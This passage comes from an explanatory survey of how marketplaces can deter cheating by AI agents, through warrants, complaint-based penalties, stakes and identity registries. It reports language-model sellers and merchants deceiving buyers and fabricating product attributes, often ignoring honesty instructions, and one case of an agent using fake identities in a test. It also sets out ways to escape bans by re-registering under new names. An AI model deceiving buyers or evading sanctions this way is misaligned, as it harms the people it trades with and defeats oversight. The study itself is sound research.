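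These questions were leading. The question about bad reviews told sellers they had earned the reviews by fraud, whether or not they had, and the question about prices described something sellers in this market could not do. The answers about the last round have some independent support, because the sellers' written reasoning during the game involved deception much more often in rounds 8 to 10.

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to an item, a deposit they forfeited if they had described the item falsely and the buyer challenged the description. The deposit on a high-quality claim was $8, and a challenge cost the buyer $1. If p is the chance of a challenge, a false claim with a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale whenever p exceeds one quarter. The deposit works within a single sale, so unlike the threat of a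 ban, it still deters false claims in the last round.

Falsely described items fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run when warrants were available. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warrants also reduced cheating by language-model sellers, but the buyers were human.

The published averages suggest that no seller forfeited a deposit. In the warrant market, sellers earned $84 per run from false descriptions, which is exactly $6 for each of the 14 items, the full profit on an unpenalised fraud. Unless the accounts leave out forfeited deposits, the remaining frauds involved items without a warrant, or items with one that no buyer challenged. But if a seller could leave off the warrant and still sell everything, the scheme gave it no financial reason to cheat less. GPT-4o may have cheated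 less because it predicted that buyers would avoid items without a warrant, or because the prompt's detailed explanation of the penalty for misleading claims made it more honest. Either way, the sellers seem to have responded to what they read about the rule, not to losing a deposit.

Lei and colleagues then posted bad news in a channel where sellers could talk to one another. With ratings alone, sellers who read about higher platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan cheated less than those in the original comparison, with 7.4 to 9.8 false items per run. Talking to one another may explain the drop, since sellers in the original comparison apparently could not do so. Warrants removed nearly all the remaining fraud after the messages about fees and loans. After the message about a price war, there were 8.0 false items per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation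 between runs.

### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace often cannot check whether a product matches its description, so it has to rely on complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using language models as merchants that write their own product listings. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of the true attributes of its own product, which came from a real brand catalogue. Any attribute the merchant added without support in the catalogue counted as fabrication. The four models tested were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

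Under heavy competitive pressure, the merchants fabricated 63 to 80 per cent of the attributes they added, even though the prompt told them to list only what their product had. The pressure also came from the prompt. One version said that beating competitors was the merchant's only objective, and the other told it to ignore "generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the instruction to be honest. The figures show that merchants often disregard an honesty instruction when another instruction conflicts with it, but they are a poor guide to how often merchants would fabricate attributes under a more ordinary prompt.

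Dishonest listings also sold better. When the same four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and a copy with invented features, they picked the copy at least 80 per cent of the time, and three almost always did.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) that makes dishonesty costly without any knowledge of the truth. A merchant's reputation r lies between 0 and 1 and recovers a little each round. If a share D of its buyers complain, the merchant loses

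c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here c sets the severity of the penalty, and τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with good reputations, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so report fewer of their lies. In the simulation τ is about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A complaint rate of 5 per cent therefore brings no penalty. At a rate of 10 per cent, the penalty is 4.6 × 0.025c = 0.115c for a merchant with a perfect reputation and 0.043c for one with a reputation of 0.2.

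The tolerance protects honest merchants from false complaints. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, but only 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty and 89 per cent under CARP without the tolerance. A real marketplace would have to estimate how many complaints are mistaken, and Yang and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the sellers with the fewest complaints. This is difficult if most merchants lie, as they did in this simulation. The value of λ also depends on an assumption about buyers' vigilance, which nobody measured.

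To find out whether the penalty changed what merchants wrote, Yang and colleagues compared markets that had it with markets where lying went unpunished because a merchant's reputation never fell. They also tested SPARC, a short note added to a merchant's prompt only after the merchant's reputation had dropped. In the same rounds, other merchants received a placebo note of similar length that asked them to think about how their listings were organised and worded.

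| Does lying lower reputation? | Note in the prompt | Share of added attributes that merchants fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Placebo | Within 0.04 of the baseline |
| Yes | Placebo | About the same as with the placebo alone |
| Yes | SPARC, with memory | 0.17 to 0.62 lower than with the placebo alone |

The penalty alone hardly affected fabrication. The prompt told merchants that sales depended on reputation, but not that fabrication would lower it, and they did not work this out from their falling scores. CARP still prevented some harm to buyers, because merchants with bad reputations sold less.

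The SPARC note reported a loss, said that whatever the merchant had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and told it to reverse the change. For a merchant that competes by adding claims, this is close to an instruction to remove them. When the note appeared only after a fall in reputation, merchants started fabricating again as soon as their reputation recovered. A second version repeated the message for the rest of the run, and fabrication stayed at 0.20 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. That version also said that only reversing the change had restored sales, although a merchant seeing it for the first time had not yet reversed anything.

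Yang and colleagues call the outcome self-interested honesty because merchants kept fabricating where lying carried no penalty. But those merchants never received the SPARC note. Separating the effects of the loss and the instruction would require giving the same note to merchants who had lost nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a sanction can work through the operator, who could add such a note after a penalty, than that the penalty deters the agent itself.

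Telling merchants the rule in advance was less effective than SPARC. In another test, the prompt in every round included a warning that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Merchants then attributed a fall in reputation or sales to a claim they had added in 27 to 69 per cent of their explanations, depending on the model. About half of the attributes they added were still fabrications, compared with 6 to 31 per cent under SPARC. In the earlier test of honesty instructions, however, a warning about the reputation penalty reduced fabrication to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while Gemma and Llama remained at 81 and 72 per cent.

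If a marketplace tolerates some complaints, merchants can gain by lying just enough to stay below the limit. Yang and colleagues explained this strategy to merchant agents without giving them the exact limit. The agents lied too much, fabricating 47 to 77 per cent of what they added, and their reputations collapsed. They still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers, whereas a merchant that calculated perfectly would have misled only about 2 per cent. A well-designed penalty can therefore fail to restrain an agent that is bad at working out its own interest.

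### Fines that other players impose

In experiments with people, letting group members fine one another usually makes them contribute more to a common project. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tried this with six openly available Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Even the largest is modest in size by the standards of late 2026.

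In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains 1.6 tokens and the contributor loses 0.6. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can anonymously pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. A player that keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 12 more than if it had contributed them, and four of these punishments would cancel that gain. The sanction was strong enough to make free-riding unprofitable, provided the players used it on free riders.

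In the human studies that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. It lowered contributions by language models of every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players who contributed more, which may be one reason contributions fell. The largest model punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell by half a token.

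Teo warns that the choice of targets varied a lot with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt. Calling the sanction a fee, a deduction or a punishment had no consistent effect on contributions. The software recorded zero punishment whenever it could not read an answer, so the models may have punished more than the figures show.

The prompts may also explain the result. The instructions that Teo prints for the contribution decision do not mention punishment. If players in the punishment games received the same instructions, they could not have foreseen a fine when they decided how much to contribute. The result would then show only that a fine does not deter players who have not been told about it in advance.

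Teo also varied how long the players expected the game to last. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80 per cent chance of another round than when the prompt fixed the number of rounds at ten. But it contributed its usual amount in nearly every test even when the prompt announced the final round, so it did not reason backwards from the end. Smaller models did not adjust their contributions to the length of the game. Teo concludes that the models recall a typical response to a type of game and then stick to it.

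This conclusion may not apply to stronger models. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which models from several companies stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. Teo also cites *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained specifically to reason contribute less to public goods than other models.

### A shorter future

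In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models behave differently when their dealings are likely to end soon. They entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside ten simple programs. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their total score and told them the probability that the match would end after each round.

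An agent that defects against a cooperative partner immediately gains 2 points. If the partner then never cooperates again, the defector loses 2 points in every later round. These losses total 2δ/(1 − δ) on average, where δ is the chance that the match continues after each round.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Average loss if the partner stops cooperating | Cooperation by Gemini-2.5-Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o-mini |
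|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 6 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The loss is smaller than the gain only in the last row, so a player maximizing its own score should have defected there. Gemini almost always did, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more than before. GPT-4o-mini soon disappeared from the tournament because Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced low-scoring players after each phase.

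The two models reacted in clearly opposite ways only in this tournament, which Payne and Alloui-Cros ran once. GPT-4o-mini made just 194 decisions in it. In a sample of explanations from the tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of GPT-4o-mini's 10. One of GPT-4o-mini's explanations mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the match would end but still gave building trust as a reason to cooperate. Such explanations may not reveal what produced the move.

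If this behaviour carried over to a marketplace, Gemini would deal honestly while it was likely to keep trading there and cheat once it was about to leave. The threat of exclusion would make little difference to GPT-4o-mini, which cooperated even when it had almost nothing to lose. Related models may behave differently, since GPT-4o cheated some buyers in TruthMarketTwin.

### Why some threats worked and others did not

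The agents often did not know what they would be sanctioned for. The sellers in TruthMarketTwin read a full account of the warrant and cheated less, but CARP's merchants had to discover for themselves what lowered their reputation, and failed. Teo's players may not have known that fines existed when they contributed. Knowing the rule was not always enough, however. Gemma and Llama mostly disregarded the warning about reputation, and GPT-4o-mini knew how soon its matches were likely to end.

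The experiments also differed in what they told agents to pursue. Lei, Yang and Payne and their co-authors told them to maximise profit, long-run sales or total score. Teo's neutral prompt gave the players no objective, so accepting a fine did not conflict with any assigned goal. A model told to maximise profit may still not do so. GPT-4o passed up most of the profit it could have made by cheating.

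Even with access to their earlier scores and their own notes, the merchants under CARP needed the SPARC note to connect a loss with its cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, players saw only the current match, so they could not carry a reputation from one partner to the next.

Some of the variation comes from differences between models. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini played differently when given identical prompts. The SPARC note reduced fabrication by about 0.6 for Gemma and Llama, but only by 0.17 and 0.34 for the two closed models, which had fabricated less to begin with. A marketplace that tests a penalty on one model should therefore not assume it will work on another. Newer models may well be better at understanding rules and at noticing when a game is about to end, which might make them easier to deter while they expect to keep trading but quicker to cheat when they don't.

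### Agents as enforcers

The language-model buyers in TruthMarketTwin bought from sellers who cheated. Their prompt told them to use ratings, but no seller lost a sale because of a bad one. Buying was usually sensible. An item advertised as high-quality was worth its price on average if fewer than half of such claims were false, and only about 17 per cent were. The buyers also had money to spare and no reason to choose between sellers. They might have been more selective with less money.

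In the prisoner's dilemma, models differed greatly in how readily they forgave a partner that had exploited them. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran one tournament that included Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In the round after being exploited, Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. Forgiveness can restore a useful relationship after a mistake, but a marketplace full of forgiving buyers would do little to deter cheats. If agents do much of the buying, a marketplace may have to block bad sellers itself instead of expecting its customers to avoid them.

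### Partners that never forgive, and sellers that start afresh

Matches against Grim Trigger were the closest any of these agents came to facing a permanent ban. This program cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. In the tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending each round, Gemini-2.5-Flash cooperated in 70 per cent of its moves against Grim Trigger, compared with 85 per cent overall. Grim Trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have done so whenever cooperation broke down. Gemini averaged 21.9 points per match, about 7 fewer than it could have expected from unbroken cooperation, though 20 matches of random length are a small sample. The prompt did not specify what kind of partner Gemini faced, so Gemini could not have known that one defection would end cooperation for good.

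The prisoner's dilemma tournaments removed low-scoring players between phases. This changed which strategies survived, but it could not have influenced how an agent played, because the prompts did not warn agents about removal.

From a certain round onwards, TruthMarketTwin let sellers wipe their ratings and start again, although none had been excluded. Sellers did so 10.6 times per run, or about once each. A seller could take only one action per round, so starting again probably meant losing a round's sales. It brought no benefit, because buyers bought everything regardless of ratings. GPT-4o apparently gave up sales for a clean record even where a bad one did no harm. A banned seller would have a much stronger reason to start again, but none of the four experiments banned a seller and then let it come back under a new name.

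## Cheap new identities and what raises their price

A ban takes away an agent's whole future income only if the agent cannot come back. Suppose a marketplace bans a ticket seller, and three periods later its operator registers the same agent under a new name for a fee of 1. In the running example, an agent in good standing earns 10 per period and has a discount factor of 0.95, so the three lost periods are worth

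10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 27.1

today. With the fee, the ban costs about 28 instead of 190. If the marketplace catches half of all frauds, the threat now deters only frauds worth up to about 14, down from 95.

Lineage records and identity binding prevent some whitewashing of this kind. When neither links a new agent to a banned one, a marketplace cannot tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to an honest beginner or a returning cheat. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities during a test.

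The figure of 28 assumes that buyers treat the new name exactly like the old one. They have good reason not to.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation is possible when anyone can change names for free. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs each period. If both players cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, they earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Players can look up what any name has done, but they can't tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

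If players had to keep their names, a mild punishment would be enough to deter cheating. When a player cheated somebody, the others could cheat it once in the next period. The cheater would gain 1 and then lose 2 if it was still in the group, so cheating would bring no expected gain as long as no more than half the players left each period. When players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer.

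The group could instead threaten to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anybody cheats. In theory this would deter everyone from cheating, but one malicious player or one typing error would end all cooperation. Suspending cooperation for only a few periods does not help in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

Making newcomers pay dues is more robust. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats it. A newcomer that accepts this counts as established from the next period on. A cheat that takes a new name has to pay the dues again, so they need to be just large enough to cancel its gain of 1. Let q be the chance that established players collect dues in a given period. The cheat is still in the group with probability 1 − α. If it meets an established player, it loses 2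 when that player collects. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the 1 it could have collected itself under its old name. In a large group where mistakes are rare, the dues cancel the gain if

(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1, which gives q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players have to collect dues about 58 per cent of the time.

Dues waste some of the gains from trade, because the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains only 1. Average income falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5 per cent if a tenth of the players leave each period and 14 per cent if a quarter do. If more than about 38 per cent leave each period, so that players stay for fewer than three periods on average, even dues collected every time would be too small, because q would have to exceed 1. A market full of agents created for single tasks could easily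 have turnover this high.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, for moderate turnover, no other arrangement does much better. Unless established players expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers, somebody will cheat and start again under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to let established players take something from newcomers. Charging dues only after a period in which somebody cheated would be fairer, but in a large group somebody cheats in nearly every period.

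Real markets impose dues on newcomers in various ways. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. When strangers trade playing cards online, the trader without a record sends a card first. Suspicion can also drive honest people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor. The group began to check that new members really were parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off.

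New names are free in the model, but the other players treat newcomers badly, which puts anyone who takes a new name at a disadvantage. At moderate turnover, most of the gains from trade survive. Hu and colleagues cite the result as proof that reputation formally requires costly identities, which is right if "costly" includes this disadvantage and not just a fee.

### Entry fees and one name per person

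An entry fee makes newcomers pay their dues openly, in money. If the market shares the fees among existing players, the fee itself wastes no money. But players who expect to leave soon may not get their money back, and others may stay only to collect their share.

Entry fees are harder to set when players differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the fee has to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1 and returning under a new identity. That fee keeps out poor players, who can expect to gain only about 10 from their whole time in the group. A marketplace that charged hobbyists and large firms the same fee to register an agent would likewise have to choose between excluding the hobbyists and failing to deter the firms.

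Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy that lets people stay anonymous but allows each of them only one trusted name. An intermediary checks who an applicant is and issues a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, at most one per person in each arena, such as a single marketplace. People can still use other names, but everybody distrusts those, so honest players choose the trusted identifier. Newcomers then pay neither dues nor a deterrent fee, because a cheat has no second trusted name to return under.

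The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an analogy. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant then opens the envelope and has a signed name that the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary might still guess who owns a name by watching which new name appears next, so applicants should wait a random length of time before using their new names.

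This would solve part of the privacy problem with identity binding, because a ban could stay with an operator without any record linking the operator to the name. But an operator with twenty agents would have to run them all under one name, unless the intermediary issued each person a fixed number of names. People could also apply on somebody else's behalf, as nominees do for registrations. If a marketplace banned an operator by mistake, the operator could not start again. Having one name cover many marketplaces makes bans more effective, but it also makes mistaken bans more harmful and connects activities that people may want to keep apart.

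### Reputation as something to steal with

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every player gains the same amount by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* models AI agents that can also change names, but gain more by cheating as their reputation grows.

An agent's standing in this model has two parts, both between 0 and 1. The reputation level F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business the agent handles in a period. Volume rises with both and is zero if either is zero. The paper's simulations use v = √(F × M), so an agent with F = 0.9 and M = 0.9 has a volume of 0.9, while one with equally good ratings but almost no history, M = 0.01, has a volume of about 0.095.

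In each period the agent either serves its customers or steals from them. If it is honest, it earns

f × v − a × κS × v − c(q).

Here f is its fee as a share of volume, and κS is the stake it has to deposit, also as a share of volume. The term a is the return the agent could have earned on each unit of that money elsewhere. Providing a service of quality q costs c(q), but it brings better ratings and therefore more business later. If the agent steals, it gets

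(θ − κS) × v − κR,

where θ is the share of the volume it can take. It forfeits the stake, which is what slashing means, and pays a fixed cost κR to get back into business.

For any given value of future business, theft is more attractive to an established agent that can keep its name afterwards than to one that must start afresh. If the agent keeps its name, a bad rating lowers F but not M. Suppose F and M are both 0.9, and each period's results count for a tenth of the score. A theft that earns the worst possible rating lowers F to 0.81, but volume falls only from 0.9 to about 0.86. If the agent has to start afresh with F and M at 0.01, as in the simulations, its volume falls to 0.01.

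An agent that could choose would keep its old name as long as it was worth more than a new one. To impose the harsher outcome of starting over, a marketplace has to ban the name or make one serious fraud count for much more than an ordinary bad review. New names that are easy to get are a problem only after it does this, because before that a cheat has little reason to switch.

### When a better record makes theft more tempting

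A better reputation restrains an agent if it raises the value of the agent's future fees faster than the amount the agent can steal, and tempts it if the reverse is true. The comparison is simplest when reputations change so slowly that an honest agent can expect to keep roughly its present volume. Without a stake, a unit of volume is then worth θ to a thief and f/(1 − δ) to an honest agent, where δ is the discount factor.

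Suppose the agent can steal half of its volume (θ = 0.5) and earns a 5 per cent fee (f = 0.05). If δ is 0.95, the fees on a unit of volume are worth 0.05/0.05 = 1 over time, twice what the agent could steal, so a better reputation gives it more to lose by stealing. If δ is 0.85, the fees are worth only 0.33, less than the 0.5 it could steal, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive.

Now suppose getting back into business costs κR = 0.1 and a new name starts with a volume of 0.01. The patient agent does best to stay honest at every volume. The impatient one does best to stay honest while its volume is below about 0.58, because theft would bring in too little to cover the cost of returning. Above 0.58 it does best to steal, having kept a spotless record until then. A marketplace that lets agents handle more money as their records improve can thus bring an honest agent to the point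 where theft is more profitable than honesty.

### How large a stake has to be

A stake reduces what the agent keeps when it steals. *Tempting the Agent* derives a simple threshold by comparing the payoffs from theft and honesty in a single period, leaving out the cost of providing good service. Theft pays more if

(θ − κS) × v − κR > f × v − a × κS × v,

which is the same as

[θ − f − (1 − a) × κS] × v > κR.

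If the expression in square brackets is positive, the left-hand side is largest for an agent with a perfect and fully mature reputation, whose volume is v(1,1). Theft does not pay more for any agent if the stake is at least

κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)]/(1 − a).

With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, κR = 0.1, v(1,1) = 1 and a = 0.02, the threshold stake is 0.35/0.98, or about 36 per cent of volume. At that stake, an agent with a volume of 1 earns about 0.043 whether it steals or not. If it steals, it gains 0.5 but loses its stake of 0.357 and pays 0.1 to re-enter. An honest agent earns a fee of 0.05, less about 0.007 for having money tied up in the stake.

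The cost of good service would raise this threshold, because only honest agents pay it. Future income lowers the threshold, often by a lot. In the slow-moving case, a stake of about 8 per cent is enough for the impatient agent (δ = 0.85), and the patient agent needs no stake at all. An agent about to finish its only task has no future income to lose and does not intend to return, so κR is zero and the threshold rises to about 46 per cent.

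These figures also hold only if every thief loses its stake. If the marketplace catches only half of them, the threshold in the one-period comparison rises from 36 to about 83 per cent of volume, because a thief loses, on average, only half the stake and pays only half the re-entry cost. The required deposit then exceeds the amount the agent could steal, and few honest sellers could afford it.

### What stakes do to agents that stay honest

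An honest agent pays to keep its stake in every period, whereas a thief loses the stake once. Over time, keeping a stake of κS costs a × κS/(1 − δ) per unit of volume. If a is larger than 1 − δ, this is more than the stake itself, and a higher stake can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. When reputations barely change, this temptation never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as the cost of the stake is below the fee. *Tempting the Agent* leaves open what happens when the cost exceeds the fee, but notes that very high stakes could then be counterproductive. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the cost.

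Higher stakes may also lower the quality of service. They make each unit of business less profitable, so honest agents have less reason to spend money on attracting more. Agents with high ratings also make less effort, because further improvement brings them little extra business. A longer record encourages effort, because good ratings attract more buyers when more evidence supports them. These results assume that no agent steals. *Tempting the Agent* concludes that a marketplace should set the lowest stake that prevents theft.

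The simulations test these ideas without assuming that reputations change slowly. In the main set-up, agents can steal 70 per cent of their volume and earn a fee of 6 per cent. The simulations measure the share of combinations of F and M at which theft is the best choice. This share generally shrank as the stake increased, and was smaller for patient agents than for impatient ones. It was also generally smaller when thieves had to start under a new name than when they could keep the old one.

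In one set of simulations with very slow reputations and δ = 0.9, theft attracted mainly agents with good records when there was no stake. Raising the stake reversed this pattern and eventually made honesty the best choice for everyone. By the model's formula, the reversal occurs at a stake of about 14 per cent of volume. When reputations changed faster, a better record increased the temptation for some agents and reduced it for others.

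The model has not been compared with data from real agent markets. It also assumes that agents always work out the best action, which the language-model agents in the experiments often failed to do. The simulations are therefore more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect than for deciding how large a stake should be.

### What each measure costs an honest newcomer

Suppose a marketplace wants to deter a fraud worth 60 in the running example, and a banned agent could otherwise return immediately under a new name and earn 10 per period. The marketplace catches only half of all frauds, so getting caught has to cost the agent about 120. The table shows how large each measure would have to be if the marketplace used it alone.

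| Measure | Size needed to deter the fraud | What an honest newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period without sales | 20 periods | 20 periods' income, worth about 122 |
| Probation with an income of 2 per period | 31 periods | 8 per period for 31 periods, worth about 121 |
| Entry fee | About 126 | About 126, however soon it leaves |
| Stake, returned when the agent leaves | 120 | About 6 per period for having money tied up |

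A waiting period, probation or fee burdens an honest newcomer about as much as a cheat returning under a new identity, because the marketplace cannot tell them apart.

Waiting is the most wasteful measure, since nobody gains from the sales the newcomer does not make. It is also easy to defeat, because an operator can register spare names in advance and let the waiting period run while the first agent is still trading. A spare name removes the three-period wait described at the start of this section, so the ban costs the operator about 1 instead of 28.

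Probation is harder to prepare for if it requires real sales on poor terms, because the operator must make those sales under every spare name. The operator may still avoid the losses by having its agents trade with one another and fake the reviews. If probation counts sales instead of time, software can also finish it quickly by making tiny sales. Friedman and Resnick find that restricting newcomers to small deals wastes more than letting established players profit at newcomers' expense. In a marketplace, low introductory prices would similarly be better than a limit on sales, because buyers would gain what the newcomer gave up.

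An entry fee of 126 keeps out honest agents that do not plan to stay long, because a newcomer earning 10 per period needs 20 periods to recover it. But nobody has to decide who cheated before collecting the fee. Friedman and Resnick see this as the fee's advantage over a forfeitable deposit on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities.

A stake is much cheaper for short-lived agents. An agent that trades for a single period earns 10 and gives up about 6 by having 120 tied up until the next period. But it must first raise the 120, which may be impossible for a small operator, and it must trust whoever decides when to slash the stake. If an honest agent has a 5 per cent chance of losing its stake by mistake in each period, its total cost rises to about 12 per period, which is more than the 10 it earns.

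### Names tied to a physical device

Another way to make names scarce is to require a separate piece of hardware for each one. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry of AI agents and robots that works this way. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, which had not adopted it by late October 2026.

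Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a built-in key that the manufacturer has certified. Some plug-in security tokens can also prove which physical device they are. To register a ticket-selling agent, its operator would use one of these devices to answer a cryptographic challenge. A registrar would check the manufacturer's certificate and derive a fingerprint from the chip's key or the token's serial number. If the fingerprint was not already in the index, the agent would receive a free, permanent identifier. That chip or token could never support another identity, even after the agent had retired. All registries worldwide would have to share one index, because otherwise an operator could use the same device to get a new identifier from each registry.

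Marketplaces, not the registry, would record conduct and issue bans. A banned operator would need another device to get a new identity of the same standing. An agent could have several devices, such as backups, but they would all belong to one identity.

In the April 2026 version of the draft, Drake made the general claim that each identity would require its own physical device. The October version limits this claim to two of the five assurance levels, those based on TPMs and physical tokens. At the lower levels, a cloud company can create as many virtual chips as it likes, and anyone can create new software keys. Agents without special hardware can still register at the lowest level.

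The price of a device works like an entry fee for a returning cheat. If a token costs 50 in the running example, the threat of a ban deters frauds worth up to about 24. Unlike a stake, this price does not grow with the amount of money the agent handles, so it will hardly deter a large theft. It is more useful against someone who wants a thousand names at once, because a thousand tokens would cost 50,000. But a criminal who controlled many hijacked computers might be able to use their chips for free.

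This hardware requirement also burdens honest operators. A server normally has one TPM, so an operator running twenty agents on it would need nineteen tokens to register them all at the top two levels. Someone who buys a used computer may find that its chip already belongs to another identity. Agents that run in the cloud without a physical device of their own have to register at a lower level, and Drake suggests in the April version that a financial service might refuse them. Software-only agents would avoid the cost of a device, but Drake expects them to earn their reputations over time.

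## What open agent registries record, and how far it can be believed

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, meant to let agents from different organisations find and trust one another without any earlier relationship. Drake's registry would ration identities and leave marketplaces to record what agents do, but under ERC-8004 registering an agent costs only a transaction fee, and the registries hold a record of its conduct that anyone can read or add to. They have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

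A buyer could use a registry's record to turn away a ticket seller that had cheated someone else. This works only if the people who wrote the record had dealt with the seller and told the truth about it.

### Who can write what

The standard describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that points to a description file. This file may list services and a payment address. The agent's owner writes it and can change it at any time, and nobody checks whether the description is true.

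The reputation registry holds reviews. A buyer who paid for tickets and received nothing could post an entry with the seller's number, the buyer's blockchain address, a numerical value and two tags for what the value measures. The entry can also link to a file with details of the task and the payment. The registry rejects reviews from the agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. It accepts reviews from everybody else, including people who have never dealt with the agent. QuickNode (2026), a company that runs a website for browsing the registries, explains that the agent can reply to a review, but only the address that posted the review can revoke it. A revoked review stays visible and is marked as revoked.

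The version of the standard now in use lets reviewers post without the agent's permission. An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards website required the agent's signed permission. That would have stopped strangers from smearing an honest ticket seller, but it would also have let a dishonest one refuse permission to the buyers it meant to cheat.

The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. Under the same draft, the agent's owner picks a validator, which might repeat the job, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100. The owner of a bad agent could therefore pick a lenient validator or never request a check. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry running on the main networks by mid-May 2026, so buyers have had only reviews to rely on.

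### Identities that can change hands

An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, like those used to trade digital art. If the ticket seller's owner sells the token, the reviews go with it, and the new owner can run different software under the same identity. A good record therefore has resale value, which has mixed effects on honesty, as it does when firms can sell their names. The registry publishes each transfer, so a careful customer can notice a change of owner. But an owner can instead hand over the secret key that controls the token, which leaves no public trace.

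A transfer does not necessarily mean somebody has sold a reputation. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base, a cheaper network that also hosts the registries, and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses. It was probably distributing them to users.

An agent's record on one network is also a poor guide to its record on another. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had reviews on both Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), another cheap network, and found no correlation between their scores on the two. An agent banned on one network can therefore still have a good score on another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to link an agent's identities across networks and to keep penalties on its record even if the agent later removes a link. But an agent that expected penalties could avoid creating the links.

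### Why there is no single score

The reputation registry stores reviews but does not compute an official score. Users can get an average of the reviews from reviewers they select, and can also filter by tag. Two buyers can therefore get different averages for the same seller. The designers expected other services to develop better ways of scoring.

The values are hard to compare because some are ratings out of 100, while others are response times in milliseconds, revenues in dollars, or a 1 for "yes". Values with the same tag can also be on different scales. On Ethereum, half of the values tagged "review" were 4 or lower, but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. QuickNode avoids mixing such values by calculating its own score from a short list of tags. Somebody has to decide which reviewers and tags to count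 before a rule such as "refuse any agent below 70" has a clear meaning.

A single review can also distort a plain average, because the registry accepts values of up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One new review of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

### Most registered agents do nothing visible

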